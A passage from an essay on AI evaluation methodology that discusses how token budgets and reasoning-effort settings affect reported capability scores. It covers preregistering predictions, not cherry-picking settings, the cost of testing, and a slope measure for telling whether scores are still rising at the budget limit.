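The cyber estimate includes the token limit, the most important single item to report, but a reader also needs to know how the model would perform with more tokens. On AISI's suite of cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that some models' performance curves, including Sonnet 4.5's, were still rising at 20 times the cap. The 16-minute estimate is therefore better read as what the model could do on a small budget.

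In the same study, Sonnet 4.5's progress on The Last Ones, the 20-hour network exercise, levelled off within the tested range of token budgets, and the researchers think it had probably reached the limit of its abilities. A larger budget would probably have raised the 16-minute figure, but the model could not complete a long attack even with 100 million tokens, at least in AISI's setup. Most of this could have been reported in one added sentence: "Scores on similar tasks were still rising at 20 times this budget, but the model stalled on a much longer exercise."

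### Can "use more effort" excuse any failure?

A defender of a model can answer every failure by saying that the model would have passed with more reasoning, a better prompt or a larger budget. If the next run fails too, the defender can ask for still more. Used this way, the defence is useless because no result could disprove it.

The remedy is to name the conditions before the run. The International Network describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. STREAM likewise has a criterion asking companies what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. The same can work on a small scale for a viral example. Someone who thinks that GPT-5.2 failed the car wash question because reasoning was off could make this prediction:

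1. The model version, the question, the answer format and the gateway stay the same.
2. One set of 20 tries uses effort "none" and another uses "medium".
3. If the explanation is right, the second set will have clearly more correct answers. If the model fails all 20 tries at medium effort, the explanation is wrong for that setting.

The runs with reasoning effort set to "none" are necessary because the company may have updated the model since the original failure. If all twenty runs at medium effort failed, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate at that setting is below about 14%.

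The defender could then move on to "high", but that would be a new prediction that needs its own test. Each step up also makes the defence less relevant to ordinary users, who would have to wait longer and pay more.

It is hard to change only one condition at a time. STREAM's sample table of results for an invented model, which is meant to show good reporting, changes two at once. The model scores 52.6% with an improved harness, and 63.7% when the evaluator also raises the resource limit and keeps the best of five answers. Readers can't tell from these scores how much of the 11-point gain came from the higher limit and how much from picking the best answer.

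A defender also shouldn't try many settings and report only the one that worked. If each of 20 settings has a 5% chance of producing a pass by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by rewording a question until the model fails and then publishing only the last version. Both should report how many attempts they made.

### The cost of testing every setting

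The other objection is that complete testing costs too much. Testing five effort levels and four token budgets on AISI's 71 cyber tasks, with five tries at each, would take 7,100 runs. At AISI's average of $10 per run, the 1,775 runs at the largest budget alone would cost around $17,750. Few outside evaluators could pay that for every new model. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which parts evaluators with little money should do first.

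Most of the items in the list above are quick to report because the evaluator already knows them. Writing down the effort level, the token limit and the number of truncated runs takes a few minutes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

Comparing token budgets also takes fewer runs than it seems, because one set of runs at the largest feasible budget gives the whole capability curve. The 355 runs at one effort level can then replace four separate sets.

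The evaluator can then report two budgets, the full limit T and half of it, and check whether the score was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the limit as

g = (S(T) − S(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where S is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. They count anything under one point as nearly flat. AISI's example of a model that gains 5.4 points per doubling has a slope of about 18, so its score at the limit is clearly an underestimate of what a larger budget would bring.

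On small tests, the evaluator should also publish the number of runs that succeed in the second half of the budget. With 355 runs, one such success adds 0.28 points, which gives a slope of 0.9 and the label "flat". Two give a slope of 1.9 and the label "still rising". A single lucky run can therefore change the label, and the count helps readers judge how much to trust it.

If the score is still rising, the evaluator should present it as a minimum, for example "at least 30% with 50 million tokens". If it is flat, some other limit may be the cause. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or time can flatten the curve while the model still has tokens left. The low end of the curve is also useful because it shows what people with little money could do with the model, including those who want to misuse it.

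For chatbots, an evaluator can test two effort levels instead of two budgets. Results at the default level show what users get, and results at the highest level the evaluator can run give some idea of what the model can do beyond that. Asking a question like the car wash one ten times at each level takes 20 calls, far fewer than the 530 in Opper's second round.
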